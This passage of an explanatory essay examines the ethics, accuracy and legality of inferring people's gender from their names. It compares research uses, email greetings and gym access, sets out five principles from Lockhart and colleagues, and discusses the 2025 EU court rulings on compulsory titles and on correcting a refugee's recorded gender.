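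Lockhart and colleagues also cite research linking misgendering to poor health and violence. In one of these studies, Lagos (2019) compared the gender people reported with the gender inferred from their voices, and used a mismatch as a sign that others misgender them. This evidence is about everyday life, where people usually notice how strangers address them. It is also correlational, so other kinds of discrimination could explain some of the difference in health.

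Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who know, or could easily find out, how someone has labelled them. Lockhart and colleagues call the practice "insidious" when people never learn of the label, and place it in a long history of scientists and officials using gender categories to control populations. Their argument is historical and moral, and they cite no measurement of harm to such people. The evidence that a misaddressed email causes harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an unpublished label in a national count does. The objection that labelling people wrongs them, whether or not it harms them, applies to both.

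### Four uses compared

In *Gender Bias in Big Data Analysis*, Misa (2022) individually identified computer scientists who published between 1950 and 1980 and compared the results with the labels from three commercial tools. Many people from that period have died, so a survey would miss them, and identifying everyone by hand takes far longer than running a program. The case for inferring gender from names in a historical count like this is therefore strong, provided that the historian checks a sample by hand and publishes totals without the individual labels. The historian should also state that the count leaves out non-binary people.

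In an audit of employers, a researcher sends out job applications that are identical except for the name, which is a woman's on some and a man's on others. Like the audits of language models, this one misgenders no real person, and it measures the expectations that people attach to names. Gautam and colleagues accept studies of how people perceive names, but they are more hesitant about research on language models in which researchers invent people and assume their gender from their names. They call it "marginally acceptable" because it still reinforces the idea that a name reveals a person's gender.

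The argument that inferring gender helps measure inequality doesn't apply to a shop that infers it to write "Dear Ms Martin" in an email. The customer sees any mistake, and the shop could avoid it by writing "Hello" or using the customer's full name. Even a very accurate tool would make some mistakes for little benefit.

Mistakes matter most when inferred gender controls access to a service. One such mistake shut a doctor out of the women's changing room at her gym. In a gym with 5,000 members, an error rate of 1% would give 50 people the code to the wrong room. The gym already asks new members for their details, so a lack of self-reports can't justify inferring gender, and neither can the need to measure inequality.

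### The five recommendations

Lockhart and colleagues offer five principles for using names responsibly. They say the right one depends on the data and the question, so a study doesn't have to follow all five.

1. **Refuse when inference isn't justified.** Scholars rarely infer disability, class or sexuality from names, however useful that information would be. Lockhart and colleagues think that people make an exception for gender because they wrongly assume it is accurate and harmless.
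2. **Match the method to the question.** Names suit studies of how others see people, but not studies of identity, legal status or biology. One suitable study asked whether journals treat authors with East Asian names differently from authors with British ones.
3. **Build the tool for the population.** In Indramayu, a part of Indonesia, researchers used local knowledge to infer how religious families were from whether they gave their children Javanese, Indonesian or Arabic names. The same tool would fail almost anywhere else.
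4. **Use only groups for which names work well.** The study of journals avoided comparing Black and White Americans, whose names overlap too much. The cost is that researchers can't answer some important questions.
5. **Estimate totals only, and check them on the people being studied.** A survey of part of the group can show how far the total is wrong and in which direction.

The table applies each principle to the four uses.

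| Principle | Historical count | Employer audit | Email greeting | Access to a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse unjustified inference | Permitted, with a good reason | Permitted | Not permitted, since a neutral greeting works | Not permitted, since staff can ask |
| Match method to question | Permitted only for how others read the names | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Build for the population | Permitted, with records from the right time and place | Permitted, with names that local employers know | Fewer errors, but still no need to infer | Fewer errors, but still no need to infer |
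| Use only accurate groups | Permitted, for a narrower count | Permitted, with strongly gendered names | Fewer errors, but some people would still get the wrong greeting | Fewer errors, but some people would still lose access |
| Totals only, with a check | Permitted | Permitted, since it compares average responses | Not permitted | Not permitted |

The principles conflict on whether names can be used to count the women among historical authors. Matching the method to the question seems to rule out names if the count is meant to reflect authors' own sense of gender. Yet Lockhart and colleagues illustrate the principle about totals by suggesting that names be used to estimate what proportion of sociology authors are men. That suggestion is consistent with the first principle only because their survey shows how far such an estimate is from people's own answers. Historians can usually check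 their estimates only against biographies and similar records, which may show only how others saw the person.

The principle about totals also rules out putting each person's inferred gender into a statistical model, as researchers often do to see whether it predicts pay or citations, for example. Lockhart and colleagues advise against this because errors in the inferred gender are related to race, disability and sexuality, so researchers could mistake the effect of one for the effect of another.

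They also suggest that the companies that build the tools return only totals for a list of names, which would prevent customers from labelling individuals. Another suggestion is to report shared names separately from rare ones, which would also respect people who chose a shared name to avoid a gender label.

### Asking people directly

Mihaljević and colleagues conclude that studies of authors can include every gender only if authors define their own gender and researchers stop inferring it from names and photographs. They considered asking a sample of authors, but many papers give an email address for only one author, some people wouldn't reply, and it was unclear whether the law allowed researchers to use the addresses for this purpose. Each new study would also have to ask again. A permanent website where researchers could state their gender once would avoid this repetition, but it would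 need a lasting organisation to support it and might take many years to become widely used.

A low response rate can make a total less accurate even when every answer is true. Suppose a field has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 16% of the women reply to a survey but only 12% of the men. The overall response rate is 14%, the same as in the survey by Lockhart and colleagues. Since 160 women and 120 men replied, the field appears to be 57% women when the true figure is 50%. A tool could misclassify several percent of both groups and still give a figure closer to 50%. The random-sample correction described earlier is therefore often the better choice for totals.

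Asking people their gender gives much better information about individuals, and it is the only way to count non-binary people. Some people will still decline. In the same survey, 628 participants (about 3%) didn't report a gender.

Both surveys and inference from names raise privacy concerns. A survey collects facts that a name can't reveal, such as whether someone is transgender, and a leak could expose people who haven't told their colleagues. Lockhart and colleagues keep their survey responses private for this reason. Inference doesn't require anyone to disclose anything, but it also gives people no chance to refuse. An optional question with a "prefer not to say" answer is a reasonable compromise, as long as nobody then uses first names to guess the gender of people who declined to answer.

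### Leaving gender out

For a greeting, the simplest solution is to record no gender. Mihaljević and colleagues would also like publishing and hiring to ignore gender as far as possible. But a process that ignores gender can still produce unequal results, and detecting them requires recording gender. The same researchers want journals to publish their rejection rates for women and men, which journals can do only if they know the gender of the people who submit papers. A journal could ask authors for their gender, hide the answers from editors and reviewers, and use them only for statistics.

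Gautam and colleagues suggest that some questions don't need a count. Interviews and case studies can show how people experience discrimination, in their own words and with their consent. These methods can replace name-based counts only when the question isn't about numbers, because they can't show how common discrimination is.

### Compulsory titles in European law

Two rulings in 2025 by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) bear on these questions, although neither concerned names. Both interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

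The first case began when Mousse, a French association, complained that the railway company SNCF Connect made online customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" to buy a ticket. The French data protection authority rejected the complaint in 2021, on the grounds that addressing customers by title was normal practice. Mousse went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the CJEU for guidance.

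The GDPR allows an organisation to process personal data only on certain grounds, and this case concerned two of them. One is that the processing is necessary to carry out a contract. The CJEU (2025) held that a railway doesn't need to know a passenger's gender identity to sell a ticket, because it can use a generic greeting. Courthouse News reports that the court's adviser had found messages in which the company already did this, opening with just "Bonjour".

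The other ground is a "legitimate interest", which can include marketing. The company must tell customers what the interest is, process no more data than it strictly needs, and not override their rights, for instance by creating a risk of discrimination. The court thought customers' first names and surnames were probably enough to personalise a message. The company and the French government argued that judges should respect national customs of politeness, but the court answered that generic greetings can be polite too.

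SNCF Connect also said it needed to know passengers' gender for night trains with carriages reserved for one gender. The court replied that the company could ask only the passengers who wanted such a service.

In July 2025 the Conseil d'État (2025) overturned the authority's decision and told it to reconsider the complaint. The court held that the GDPR doesn't forbid companies to use titles, and that SNCF Connect could have pleased customers who like titles by making the question optional. The company said it would stop collecting titles entirely by November.

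These rulings don't settle whether a company may infer a title from a first name, because SNCF Connect's customers had chosen theirs from a list. But such a company would find the reasoning hard to rebut. If a company doesn't need customers to state their gender in order to greet them, it hardly needs software to guess it. The court also accepted that people buying a train ticket don't expect the seller to process their gender identity, and they are even less likely to expect the seller to guess it.

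The rulings are a poorer guide to research and official statistics. In a case about commercial messages, the CJEU considered only two legal grounds, contracts and legitimate interests. A statistical office might instead rely on the GDPR's ground for tasks in the public interest.

### Correcting a wrong label

The second case, Deldits, concerned an Iranian refugee in Hungary. The authorities granted him asylum in 2014 on the basis of his transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that he was born female and had a male gender identity, but the authorities entered "female" in the asylum register. In 2022 they refused to correct the entry without proof of surgery.

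The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. According to the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), whether data are accurate depends on why an organisation collected them. The case concerned Hungary's record of a refugee's gender. If the entry was meant to identify the refugee, it would appear to refer to the gender in which the refugee lives. Hungary could ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but not for proof of surgery. It also could not refuse to correct the entry because its law had no procedure for recognising a change of gender.

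Courts are still deciding how broadly this applies. EU Law Analysis (2026) describes a later case in which Hungary's supreme court rejected a woman's request to correct another register. She had argued that the register should match how she lives because it recorded "sex" rather than "sex at birth".

Under the test of purpose, whether an inferred label is accurate could depend on how it is used. Suppose a shop's software marks a man called Jean as female. If the shop keeps the label as a record of his gender, it is wrong, and he has a strong argument for having it corrected. If a researcher's table records only that most people called Jean in Britain are women, the entry may be accurate for its purpose even though this Jean is a man. No court has ruled on either situation. Mousse cited Deldits to argue that compulsory titles breach the rule on accuracy, but the Conseil d'État decided the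 case on other grounds and did not rule on that argument.

A right to correction also helps only people who know the label exists, and few people learn that a researcher has labeled them.
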